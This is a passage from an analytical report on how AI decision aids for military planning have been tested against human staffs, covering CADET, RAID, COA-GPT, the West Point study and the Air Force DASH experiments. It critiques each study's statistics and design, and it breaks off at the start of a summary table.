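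### Designing a fair comparison

Evaluators should test both methods on the same scenarios with the same information. If the AI-assisted staff has a live digital map and the other staff has a paper one, the comparison measures the effect of the map as well as the AI. If the software receives the exact position of every enemy unit, it doesn't have to work out where the enemy is, which is the part of the job human staffs find hardest.

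The opponent should also adapt. A scripted enemy does the same thing every time, so a plan can succeed by fitting the script. A competent enemy would notice that the main attack always comes over the northern bridge and move its artillery. Either people or software can play an adapting enemy. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a plan for American marines and other service members to fight an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. A planning tool could be tested against the same kind of enemy.

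A good trial compares three groups: people working without AI, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Suppose people score 60, the AI scores 75 and the combination scores 70. A trial without the AI-only group would show a gain of ten points, but it would not show that people were overruling the software's good advice more often than its bad advice. If the combination had scored 80, people and AI would have been correcting each other's mistakes, and there would be a strong case for keeping both. Researchers can test the AI alone entirely in simulation, without giving software real authority.

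Simulations contain chance events, such as breakdowns, bad weather and missed shots, so one run proves little. Analysts repeat the runs and use statistics to decide how many they need. The usual formula for the number of runs on each side is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference the analysts want to detect and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from run to run. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where there is none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. To detect a gain of 5 points when the standard deviation is 10, analysts need 2 × 7.85 × 100 ÷ 25, or about 63 runs in each group. Detecting half that gain would take four times as many.

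Analysts need fewer runs if they match them. A simulation decides chance events using a list of random numbers, which is set by a starting value called a seed. If both methods get the same seed, they can face the same storm and lose the same truck, so less of the difference between their scores is due to luck. If the matched scores have a correlation of 0.7, the analysts multiply the 63 runs by 1 − 0.7 and need only about 19 matched pairs. The programmers must give each kind of chance event its own list, because if weather and gunnery share one, a single extra shot changes the weather for the rest of the battle.

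These numbers are enough to estimate averages but not the rate of rare disasters. If analysts see no disaster in 63 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An army that expects to use a tool in hundreds of battles would want far stronger evidence.

Wargames with human players are much harder to repeat than computer simulations. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, a US Naval War College wargame that occupied more than 700 people for nine days of 20 hours each. Repeating a game of that size 63 times is impractical. An easier method is to have several small staffs each write a plan and then run every plan many times in a simulation. Several staffs are still needed, because analysts who run one staff's plan a thousand times learn a lot about that plan but almost nothing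 about how staffs in general would do. Analysts can get more data from each staff by having it plan one scenario with AI and a similar one without, as long as half of the staffs start with the AI.

Turning a wargame into a program has a similar limit, because the program has to replace the players with rules. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes using AI-assisted coding to run a logistics board game repeatedly. Chretien, a retired US Army officer, designed the game, in which players supply a whole theatre of war. Repeated runs can show how often a supply chain fails, but they cannot show what a worried logistics officer would have changed after several failures.

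### The West Point battalion study

In 2023, a group of cadets, researchers and teachers at West Point used simulation to estimate what a decision aid might do for a battalion. *An Analytic Framework for Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Automation*, by Mitchell, Sheffield and colleagues, describes a battalion that has to clear a defended village so that its brigade can go on to take an airstrip. The group ran the battle in OneSAF, a US Army simulation, 30 times with an AI advantage and 30 times without.

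They then combined the results into a single score for mission effectiveness. They had consulted 32 experts, and weighted the measures by comparing them in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). For example, if there were only two measures, and avoiding losses were three times as important as speed, avoiding losses would get a weight of 0.75 and speed would get 0.25. They converted each result to a number from 1 to 100, and the score is the weighted sum of these numbers.

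| Average over 30 runs | Without AI advantage | With AI advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly losses | 238 | 233 |
| Enemy killed | 112 | 106 |
| Minutes before the enemy detects the battalion | 580 | 569 |
| Minutes to reach the mission's goals | 359 | 353 |
| Minutes from sensor to shooter | 11 | 7.7 |
| Effectiveness score from average results | 39.6 | 43.7 |
| Effectiveness score from median results | 39.9 | 39.7 |

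The paper concludes that decision aids generally improved effectiveness, but the simulation included no AI because outside software is hard to integrate with OneSAF. The researchers represented the decision aid by raising the battalion's top speed from 4.15 to 88.99 kilometres an hour and by adding a reconnaissance task, with extra support from another company. The same settings could equally describe a battalion with faster vehicles and better scouts. The simulation therefore estimates how a battalion would perform if AI made it faster and better informed, without testing whether AI does so.

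Several of the results follow from those settings. A faster battalion meets the enemy sooner, so the enemy detects it sooner. It also spends less time at the village and has less time to shoot, so it kills fewer of the enemy. Both effects, which Mitchell and colleagues point out, lower the score because the scoring rewards staying hidden and killing more. Other results are harder to explain. A 21-fold rise in top speed shortened the mission by only six minutes out of 359, which suggests that something other than the speed setting was limiting the battalion's pace.

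The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. Judging by the published percentiles, friendly losses had a standard deviation of about 38. With 30 runs with AI and 30 without, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about ten between the two averages, so a difference of five is not evidence of a real effect. Detecting a real difference of that size would take about 900 runs of each kind. The rise in the score probably comes largely from the time from sensor to shooter, where the average fell by almost a third but the median barely changed, from 2.99 to 2.86 minutes. A few very slow engagements seem to have pulled up the average in the runs without AI.

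The score also depends on the weights the experts chose. The AI advantage improved four of the six averages and worsened two, so the faster battalion would have scored lower if the experts had cared mainly about staying hidden and killing the enemy. The simulation also supplied no usable data for some of the measures the experts wanted, so the researchers entered the same values on both sides for those. The paper cites an Army claim that AI can make soldiers up to ten times as effective, but its own results are far from supporting that. Its method is more useful, because it makes the goals and weights explicit enough for others to dispute.

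### COA-GPT's battle in a video game

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested an early version of the US Army's experimental planning tool of the same name in a modified copy of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A language model, either GPT-4 Turbo or a related version that could read images, received the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit on both sides. It then generated a plan that gave each friendly unit one order. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but the test's design is still instructive.

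The scoring gave 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost or forced back across a bridge. As the paper lists them, the rules gave no points for seizing the objective, which was the mission. They also gave friendly and enemy losses equal weight. Once the force is across the river, destroying 15 enemy units and losing 5 earns the same score as destroying 10 and losing none, though most commanders would prefer the second outcome.

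Without human help, the text-only version of COA-GPT beat earlier AI methods on average. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. The expert, who played 15 times, also lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. COA-GPT lost more units than any other method.

The test compared control during the battle as well as planning. The expert controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout, and the earlier AI methods also kept control during the battle, while COA-GPT issued its orders once at the start and could not change them. Goecks and Waytowich think this may explain COA-GPT's higher losses. If so, the results understate how good its plans were. In a fair comparison of planning, the expert would also have given each unit one order at the start and been unable to change it.

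The comparison favours COA-GPT, but the human feedback makes it harder to interpret. The researchers gave the software the same two instructions every time. The second told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges, divide most of the other units into two groups and send the groups towards the enemy's two artillery units, which is a large part of a plan. No run tested a person's plan without the software, so the comparison can't show how much the software added.

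The enemy units held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, and opened fire when something came within range. A plan to attack the artillery worked partly because the artillery did not move. Goecks and Waytowich planned to replace this enemy with one that had its own intentions.

The effective sample was also smaller than the number of runs suggests. The researchers ran each of five plans ten times, for 50 runs per version. But the game is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of one plan give similar results. If nine-tenths of the variation comes from differences between the plans, the 50 runs carry about as much information as five or six independent ones, which is far too few to establish a gap of 3.4 percent in either direction.

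The claim about speed is sounder. COA-GPT produced plans in seconds, while the best earlier AI method needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. But the paper did not time a human staff on the same problem, so it does not measure a speed advantage over human planners.

### The simulators now under construction

Newer projects connect language models to detailed military simulations. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US armed forces, announced its GenWar Lab in October 2025. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2025), the lab supports wargames and tabletop exercises for military decision-makers. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* describes a version in which users state what they want in ordinary language and a language model sets it up in AFSIM, an established simulation of combat in the air, at sea, on land and in space. AFSIM then calculates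 the results from physics.

With this division of work, the language model does not have to guess whether a missile would reach its target. But it can still misunderstand the user. If a planner tells a unit to hold fire until the convoy has passed and the model enters the wrong convoy, AFSIM will correctly calculate the results of the wrong plan. AFSIM's physics also cannot determine what the enemy would choose to do. Army Times reports that AI agents will play staff advisers and enemy leaders in the lab's games, and these agents may not behave like real leaders even if the missiles fly correctly. NextGen Defense reports that the laboratory is adapting GenWar for classified networks, where it could use secret data about enemy forces. That data should improve estimates of enemy equipment more than estimates of enemy decisions.

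The US Air Force has its own system, WarMatrix, which also works with AFSIM. The US Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes its first use, in a two-week wargame with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026. In August the Pentagon gave WarMatrix's developer, Code Metal, an $80 million contract, according to Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract*. The company expects users to develop and evaluate courses of action in hours rather than months, but this is a claim about the planning process, not about the results of the plans.

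Faster simulations allow more runs, which reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a ten-day campaign takes about 86 seconds, and 63 runs for each of two methods take about three hours. But more runs don't correct errors in the model. If it overrates a missile by 30 percent, every run will include that error.

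Fast simulation is also hard to combine with human players. In Global 21, the control team used a simulation for part of finding and tracking ships. Between moves, the staff had to run the model, check its results, sort out anything unexpected and turn the data into something players could use. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to plan a game's turns around how long a model takes to run. The college also tried AI tools for analysing the game, and kept their findings separate from the human analysts' so that it could compare the two. This was sensible, because people who have already read the AI's findings can't give an independent view.

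The Pentagon wants Ender's Foundry, one of seven priority projects in its January 2026 AI strategy, to accelerate AI-enabled simulation and "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" in order to stay ahead of enemies who use AI. The quoted phrase presumably means that developers will use simulated battles to improve their software, and experience from operations to improve the simulations. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), each project has one accountable leader, an aggressive timetable and monthly reports to senior officials. It is much easier to show in a monthly report that simulations are running faster than that they have become more accurate.

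### Validation, and plans that exploit the simulator

Verification checks that a program calculates what its designers intended. Validation checks that the results match the world closely enough for a particular use. Engineers can validate a radar model against measurements from a test range, for example, but that does not make it a valid model of an air campaign. Probasco and colleagues found that few models beyond the physics-based ones had been adequately validated, and a planning tool needs those other models for most of its predictions.

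Even test-range data can be misleading. Gallitelli cites a pattern in naval history of weapons performing worse in war than in peacetime tests. If that pattern holds, a simulation that uses test results will overrate both sides' weapons and favour whichever plan relies on them more.

Analysts can also compare a model with past battles. Gallitelli mentions a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which Christopher Lawrence used to argue that force ratios and similar figures help to explain who wins. But a model can fit past battles without being able to predict others. Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and historian, calculated a side's combat power by multiplying its strength by a factor for conditions such as terrain and another for the quality of its troops. If analysts work out the quality factor from a battle's result, they have fitted the formula to that battle and can't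 also test it there. They need to set the factor using some battles and predict the results of others.

A model can be wrong about some things and still be useful for comparing two plans. If it makes every artillery strike 20 percent too deadly, but both plans use artillery equally, it may still rank them correctly. Errors that favour one plan over another can make the ranking wrong, and software that searches through many plans will tend to pick plans that benefit from those errors.

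Suppose that all the plans are equally good, and that the simulator's errors shift each plan's score up or down by about 10 points. A staff that picks the highest-scoring of three plans will overrate it by about 8 points on average, while software that picks from a thousand will overrate its choice by about 32. More runs won't help, because the simulator's error for a given plan is the same in every run. The better the software is at searching, the more it will overrate its choice, and someone who sees only the scores will mistake the overrating for an advantage.

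A plan that wins in a simulation may depend on an absurd flaw in the simulation, such as a river that vehicles can cross because a programmer left out the bank, or an enemy that never moves its guns. A person who reads the plan may notice these, but subtler flaws, such as an enemy that runs out of ammunition slightly too soon, are harder to spot. Gallitelli uses the term "tactical overfitting" for when software produces plans that are perfect for the simulated world and fail in the real one.

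The best protection against overrating the winning plan is to test it in a second simulator that other people built from other data. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the second will not, on average, overrate the plan. Officers who did not write the plan can also play the enemy and try to defeat it. A service should be especially wary of testing a tool in the simulator that developers used to improve it, because the tool may have learned the simulator's flaws. The feedback loops planned for Ender's Foundry would make this mistake easy to make.

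*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine or policy without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that outsiders can check. This is reasonable when a model both plays the enemy and determines what happens, because the whole result then depends on its output. It seems too strict when a game is used only to find questions that staff then investigate by other means. For example, a model's output might prompt planners to check their fuel, which would be useful even if its forecast of the battle were worthless.

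### The body-count objection

Some officers object to scoring plans at all. In Vietnam, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, recounts that units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and that it could not measure the enemy's determination. He cites a later book reporting that only 2 percent of American commanders thought it an effective measure. He also retells an apocryphal story in which officials in 1967 fed the numbers of ships, tanks and guns into a Pentagon computer, asked when they would win, and were told they had won in 1965.

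Gallitelli thinks COA-GPT risks repeating the mistake, because one of its measures is the number of enemy units destroyed. A commander may do better to go around the enemy and cut its supply line, but that plan could score badly. The score also leaves out civilians, morale and what happens after the battle, and it counts every loss equally.

He replies that armed forces can't plan without numbers. A staff has to decide whether three companies are enough to hold a bridge, and force ratios and rates of advance help it decide even if they can't predict the battle. He would therefore use models to plan forces but not to forecast results. That distinction is hard to maintain when comparing decision methods, because analysts who say that one method produces better plans are forecasting, at least in relative terms.

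The body count failed because units were under pressure to exaggerate it and because it measured the wrong thing. A computer counts simulated casualties accurately, but an accurate count of the wrong thing is still misleading, and the pressure to exaggerate returns as soon as units report their own results from exercises or operations. Without measurements, though, commanders would choose between methods based on impressions and the supplier's demonstration, which are at least as easy to distort and much harder to check.

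It is better to report the main measures separately than to add them up, so that a commander can see when a plan is faster but would lose more lives. Some harms also need a limit instead of a point penalty. If COA-GPT's scoring subtracted ten points for a civilian death, destroying one more enemy unit would offset the penalty. A fixed limit on expected civilian deaths would prevent that trade, though someone in authority would still have to decide where to set it.

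## Human staffs compared with AI-assisted staffs

Few published studies have given the same military problem to a staff that uses AI and a staff that doesn't. The main ones are American, although Canadian and British personnel took part in some. The two oldest used software that predates modern language models by many years, but they were designed more carefully than most later tests.

### CADET and the disguised plans

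In the 1990s the US Army began funding a planning program called CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, which took over one slow part of a staff's work. A commander describes a plan in a sketch and a few sentences, for example that one force will attack along a certain route to destroy an enemy battalion. The staff then has to work out hundreds of tasks, with their timing, routes, fuel, ammunition, likely losses and the enemy's probable reactions. CADET worked out these details from the commander's basic plan in about 20 seconds on a laptop, using rules its developers wrote after interviewing experienced planners.

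Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe a test with five brigade attacks from earlier Army exercises. They located the handwritten planning tables that human staffs had produced for each attack. CADET made its own tables from the sketches the staffs had used, and a retired officer changed no more than 2 or 3 percent of the entries. The researchers then prepared every table in two styles. One looked human, with spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations, and the other looked machine-made. Nine officers, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four of the 20 resulting plans. They did not know whether a human staff or CADET had produced a plan, and none of them saw the same battle twice.

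CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human staffs' plans 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical of current practice. The grades had a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saves time "without loss of quality", but the test was too small to show that. With only about 18 evaluations for each method, CADET's true average could have been as much as 1.5 points below the human staffs' or 1.1 points above it.

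Disguising the plans was a sensible precaution. The human plans averaged 3.9 in their original untidy style. Working back from the published averages, they scored about 4.9 when the researchers had tidied only the spelling and layout to look like a machine's. That difference is five times the gap between CADET and the human staffs, though it could be chance, since each figure comes from about nine evaluations.

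Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, nearly all of it the retired officer's review, compared with about 16 for a human staff. The human figure is an estimate because nobody had recorded how long the original staffs worked. The researchers relied on people who had seen similar exercises and remembered four or five officers working for three or four hours. The CADET figure leaves out the time taken to enter the commander's sketch. Even if a human staff needed only 12 person-hours and entering the sketch took one, CADET would have cut the work by a factor of more than eight.

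Nobody tested these plans in combat or in a simulation, so the grades measure only how sound the plans looked to experienced readers. Users found CADET's tables hard to follow, although the format was familiar. Kott and colleagues suspect that such a table works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but poorly as an explanation of someone else's. If so, a staff that receives a finished plan has to spend some of the saved time learning what it would have learned by writing the plan.

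An Army battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, later tried CADET in a more realistic setting. Eight officers planned by hand while another eight used CADET and other software. The team with software finished much faster, and the laboratory judged the two teams' work comparable in quality. It also saw no sign that the software made the plans more predictable, which had been a worry. But because only one team used each method, nobody can separate the effect of the software from differences in the officers' abilities.

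### RAID's simulated battles

DARPA's RAID program (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) tested software that predicted where enemy fighters in a city would go over the next 30 minutes and recommended countermoves. The tests were simulated battles against a live enemy, with a score at the end. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005.

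In each game, 18 friendly infantry teams and five armoured vehicles fought 20 insurgent teams for about two hours in a square kilometre of city. The friendly side's missions included protecting several buildings and rescuing a downed aircrew. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could use any tactics they liked. Each commander fought the same battle twice, once with RAID's advice and once with advice from four human experts. The researchers left several days between the two games and varied which came first. They did not tell the insurgent players whether RAID or the human experts were advising the commander, and the players said afterwards that they could not work it out.

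The score combined progress on the mission, enemy killed, friendly losses and harm to bystanders. In the second experiment, the average score over nine pairs of games was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the human staff, "with a standard deviation of 10 points" and a statistical significance of 81 percent. The paper does not explain the 10 points, which could be the spread of individual scores or of the differences between the two games in each pair.

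The 10 points is almost certainly the spread of the differences, because that reading comes closer to the paper's 81 percent significance. On that reading, the average difference has a standard error of 10 ÷ √9, or about 3.3 points. RAID's lead of 3.2 points is then 0.96 standard errors, and a one-sided test on nine pairs gives a significance of about 82 percent. If the 10 points were the spread of individual scores and the researchers ignored the pairing, the significance would be about 75 percent.

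Either way, the result falls well short of the usual 95 percent confidence level. If RAID's advice were no better than the staff's, luck would still give it a lead this large nearly one time in five. The scores are compatible with RAID raising them by almost 11 points or lowering them by more than 4. Over both experiments, RAID won 11 of 18 pairs, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about a quarter of the time. The researchers would have needed about 77 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 3.2 points.

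RAID did much better at the narrower task of prediction. Its average error in forecasting enemy positions was half that of the human staff, and it identified enemy teams with poor morale 10 to 15 minutes sooner. It was only slightly better at detecting feints, spotting four of the enemy's nine while the staff spotted three. The more accurate forecasts brought only a small and uncertain gain in the battles themselves.

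The conditions also suited software. Both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every unit, so the main difficulty was keeping track of them all. DARPA planned to remove most of this information in the next phase. Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the games could not test whether they would have chosen to. On the other hand, RAID was compared with a stronger baseline than it would usually replace, because a commander at this level would not normally have four expert advisers during a battle.

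### DASH 1 and DASH 2

The US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each experiment lasted two weeks and tested software that companies and Air Force programmers had written or adapted for one subset of those choices.

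The DASH 1 experiment in April covered choosing battlefield actions, such as striking an enemy target or refuelling a friendly aircraft. American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial analysis. With AI, the staff decided seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

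The staff always used the AI in the second scenario, after practising on the first. Practice alone probably can't explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could account for much of the rise in the number of problems handled. RAID's researchers had avoided this problem by varying the order. Cannon's remark about errors is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if the AI's error rate matched the human one while output tripled, someone had to find three times as many wrong answers.

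DASH 2, held in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. The choice can be complicated because one target may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them. Six companies and a military team wrote software for the task. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) explains that the developers first watched crews work without machine help. The final demonstrations compared crews using the software with crews working without it.

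Published accounts of DASH 2 give very different gains in speed:

- Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the experiments, said that the machines made recommendations sixteen times as fast.
- A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes by hand. The official account put the software's time at under ten seconds, which would make it at least 60 times as fast.
- Major General Robert Claude, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI ten in roughly eight seconds. That is 120 times as fast for the whole batch and 400 times as fast per plan.

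None of the accounts reconciles these figures. A commander would care most about a different figure, the total time from the arrival of a problem to the approval of a sound plan, including the minutes someone spends checking.

Checking the plans was difficult in DASH 2. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, which is about 300 solutions and three minutes per problem. Nobody can compare 300 plans in three minutes, so a battle manager would have to rely on the software's ranking and look at only the first few. The tools' usefulness then depends on how many of the top-ranked plans would work, and the published results don't include that number.

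Ohlund said that the software's error rate was similar to people's. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and he expected a single correction to raise this to more than 90 percent. Claude was more cautious, saying at a conference in September that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his example, a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. These weapons home in on heat, which cloud can hide.

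Crews will notice an error like this only if they think of the weather, because the plan may have the right target, a suitable aircraft and a weapon that would work on a clear day. They may also lack the knowledge to check some plans. DASH 2 included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites, and one battle manager told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' weapons. The software was most useful to such people because it suggested options they would not have considered, but they were also the least able to tell when an option was wrong.

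### DASH 3

In September 2025 the Air Force moved on to whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange radio signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Six companies and one military team again supplied the software.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force article, gives the main results. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". The best software reached 97 percent and was up to 90 percent faster. Ohlund said the systems could produce a plan that accounted for risk, fuel, time and routes in under a minute. The gap in quality is far larger than in CADET's test, and the article makes the strongest published claim that AI plans better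 than a human staff.

Ohlund added several cautions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The problems were meant to push people beyond their usual training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants normally work with classified networks and real performance data, but here they had unclassified approximations. The organisers also deliberately put them under time pressure.

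The software faced the same unfamiliar problems and approximate data as the people. Both received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered some of this, while "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said.

That is a real advantage, because war also produces unfamiliar problems and more information than people can remember. But the company whose tool scored 97 percent had first put all the data into a consistent form, corrected the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into something its program could use. The minute the software needed to write a plan does not include this work. In a war, someone would have to repeat part of it whenever the enemy fielded a new jammer or an ally sent figures in a different format.

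The Air Force could also have given the human crews the cleaned-up data and a simple way to search it. If their score had then risen from 48 percent to 80, most of the gap would have been due to poor access to information rather than poor planning. A searchable table takes much less work to build and check than an AI planner, so this comparison would be useful.

The published figures also compare the best tool with the average crew. Picking the top scorer overrates it, just as it does with simulated plans. If 80 percent of the plans from each of seven equally good tools would work, and judges rated 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 90 percent by luck alone. But luck is very unlikely to raise a tool's score from 48 percent to 97 unless the judges rated only a few plans, so the best tool probably did outperform the average crew on these problems. A military service would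 also buy the best tool, not the average one, but it should first test that tool again on new problems and compare it with the best crew as well as the average one.

Neither account says who rated the plans or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. CADET's researchers had taken care to hide this from their raters. The two accounts also don't make clear how complete a plan had to be to count as "viable." Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good place to start. A viable plan can still need considerable work before anyone could carry it out.

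Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant statements that language models sometimes produce. Tying the software to a fixed set of data that people had checked probably helped. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers themselves announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. Ohlund's account therefore does not show that the developers had fixed the weather error from DASH 2.

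Nobody flew the missions either, even in a simulation that scored the result. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force lists for developing a plan that is ready to execute. If every step took 19 minutes, the process would take about four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7 percent of that time. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

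The Air Force intends to automate more of the other steps. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a person "on the loop" as someone who makes final decisions after the computer has made, prioritized and ordered all the recommendations. This definition keeps a formal human decision, which the usual meaning of the phrase does not. But if the person had three minutes for each problem, they would easily end up delegating the decision to the computer in practice.

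### The follow-ups in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force tested several tools together in an experiment called MASH (the M stands for "multi"). Members of the Space Force took part for the first time. The software classified possible targets, matched them with weapons and generated courses of action. This is a harder test than DASH because errors can build up from one step to the next. If the software misidentifies a target, it may then match a suitable weapon to the wrong vehicle.

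One Air Force captain said that his team completed five or six tasks an hour with AI, up from one, according to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026). This is one officer's impression of speed. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, quotes Ohlund as saying in July that the analysis was still going on but that early trends showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed". Ohlund nevertheless concluded that the experiment confirmed AI's potential to give commanders many more viable options, although the unfinished analysis had yet to establish whether the options were viable.

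In another DASH event, which the Air Force reported in September, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) says the event aimed to find out whether air and space crews face the same decision-making problems and to try a faster way of buying software. Data on the crews' workload suggested that their problems were similar. Both aims are reasonable, but studying them does not test whether the 97 percent result holds on new problems or against better-prepared people. The Air Force has begun working out how to buy and combine such tools before publishing that test.

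### Fourteen students and two students

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a comparison of mission analysis with and without AI agents at the US Army's staff college. Fourteen students used the usual methods, with very little help from AI, and took about five hours. Two other students built a set of AI agents and finished in two hours, including an hour setting them up. The larger group spent about 70 person-hours on the work, and the pair spent about 4.

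One agent studied the whole order and produced lists of tasks, constraints and risks. A second dealt only with intelligence about the enemy and terrain. A third combined their work into a mission statement and criteria for judging plans, and a fourth turned everything into a briefing. Weist and Kepley found the AI's mission and problem statements clearer and more concise than the students'. But the software could not draw maps, and the briefing left out risk assessments because of a gap in the instructions.

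They rated the AI's briefing 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on graphics. The intelligence section scored only 30 percent, but they still concluded that the intelligence agent could fill a gap in a staff's expertise, because its written analysis was close to the students'. The software was comparable to GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed, so the missing maps may be the easiest fault to correct.

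The scoring method is a bigger problem. A score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the human briefing, so the AI would lose points for being better as well as for being worse. If the AI had found a river crossing that the students missed, its equivalence score would have fallen. The article names no outside judges, and there was only one group for each method. Two other students might have written different instructions and received a different briefing. Small Wars Journal reported that prompt wording had also changed the results when the college used an AI to judge a wargame.

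Saving person-hours also has a drawback that the test did not measure. Only two people worked through the mission instead of fourteen, so fewer would know it well when the plan went wrong. Weist and Kepley acknowledge that fluent AI text can hide disagreements that a staff would normally bring out by arguing, and that officers may stop practising the work. They reply that careful human review limits both dangers, which may be true, but the experiment did not test it. A simple check would be to change the enemy's position after the briefing and see how quickly each group adjusts.

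### The flawed plan at the Army War College

A wargame at the Army War College on 18 July 2025 shows how that kind of review can fail. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes officers on a course for senior headquarters staff playing a game set in the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start because of what they had seen in earlier games. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

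Donovan's plan looked sound but needed resources the force didn't have. The team built on it and realised about thirty minutes into the game that it would not work. Even then, one player defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call this anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one hears, and see automation bias in the player's remark.

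As the episode shows, a plan that takes seconds to write can take half an hour to reject, and the team isn't developing a better one during that time. DASH's figures leave out this delay. A possible remedy is for officers to think about a problem before they put it to an AI, as Wilcox and Metcalf want, so that they have their own ideas to compare with its answer. The brigade at Fort Polk did much the same when it kept software out of its discussion of courses of action.

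But this was one team in one game, and the paper describes its evidence as anecdotal. A colonel's flawed first draft can also anchor a staff, and junior officers may be even less willing to challenge it than a machine's. To test whether a machine's plan is harder to give up, researchers could give twenty teams the same flawed plan, tell half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that an AI did, and measure how long each team takes to abandon it.

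Wilcox and Metcalf infer more broadly, from an exercise on 1 July, that generative AI is incapable by design of the reasoning that new situations require. In the exercise, student strategists responded to a Chinese cyberattack on the United States. Neither the students nor Donovan raised Taiwan, which the instructor thought important. The scenario and the students' papers didn't mention it either. One omission by one model, which was already more than a year old, can't support such a general claim, particularly when the students made the same omission. The exercise does show that a staff can't count on an AI to notice what everyone else has missed. The students' final proposal was, perhaps to their credit, far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation.

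### What the comparisons measured

None of these studies published scores for all three of people alone, AI alone and people using AI on the same task. DASH 3 gives figures for people and for software but none for a crew using the software, which is how the Air Force intends to work. CADET's graders compared human plans with CADET plans that a person had already corrected, so their grades can't show what the correction added. Only RAID's games produced scored battle results for both of the methods compared.

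| Study | Speed or effort | Quality of plans or predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
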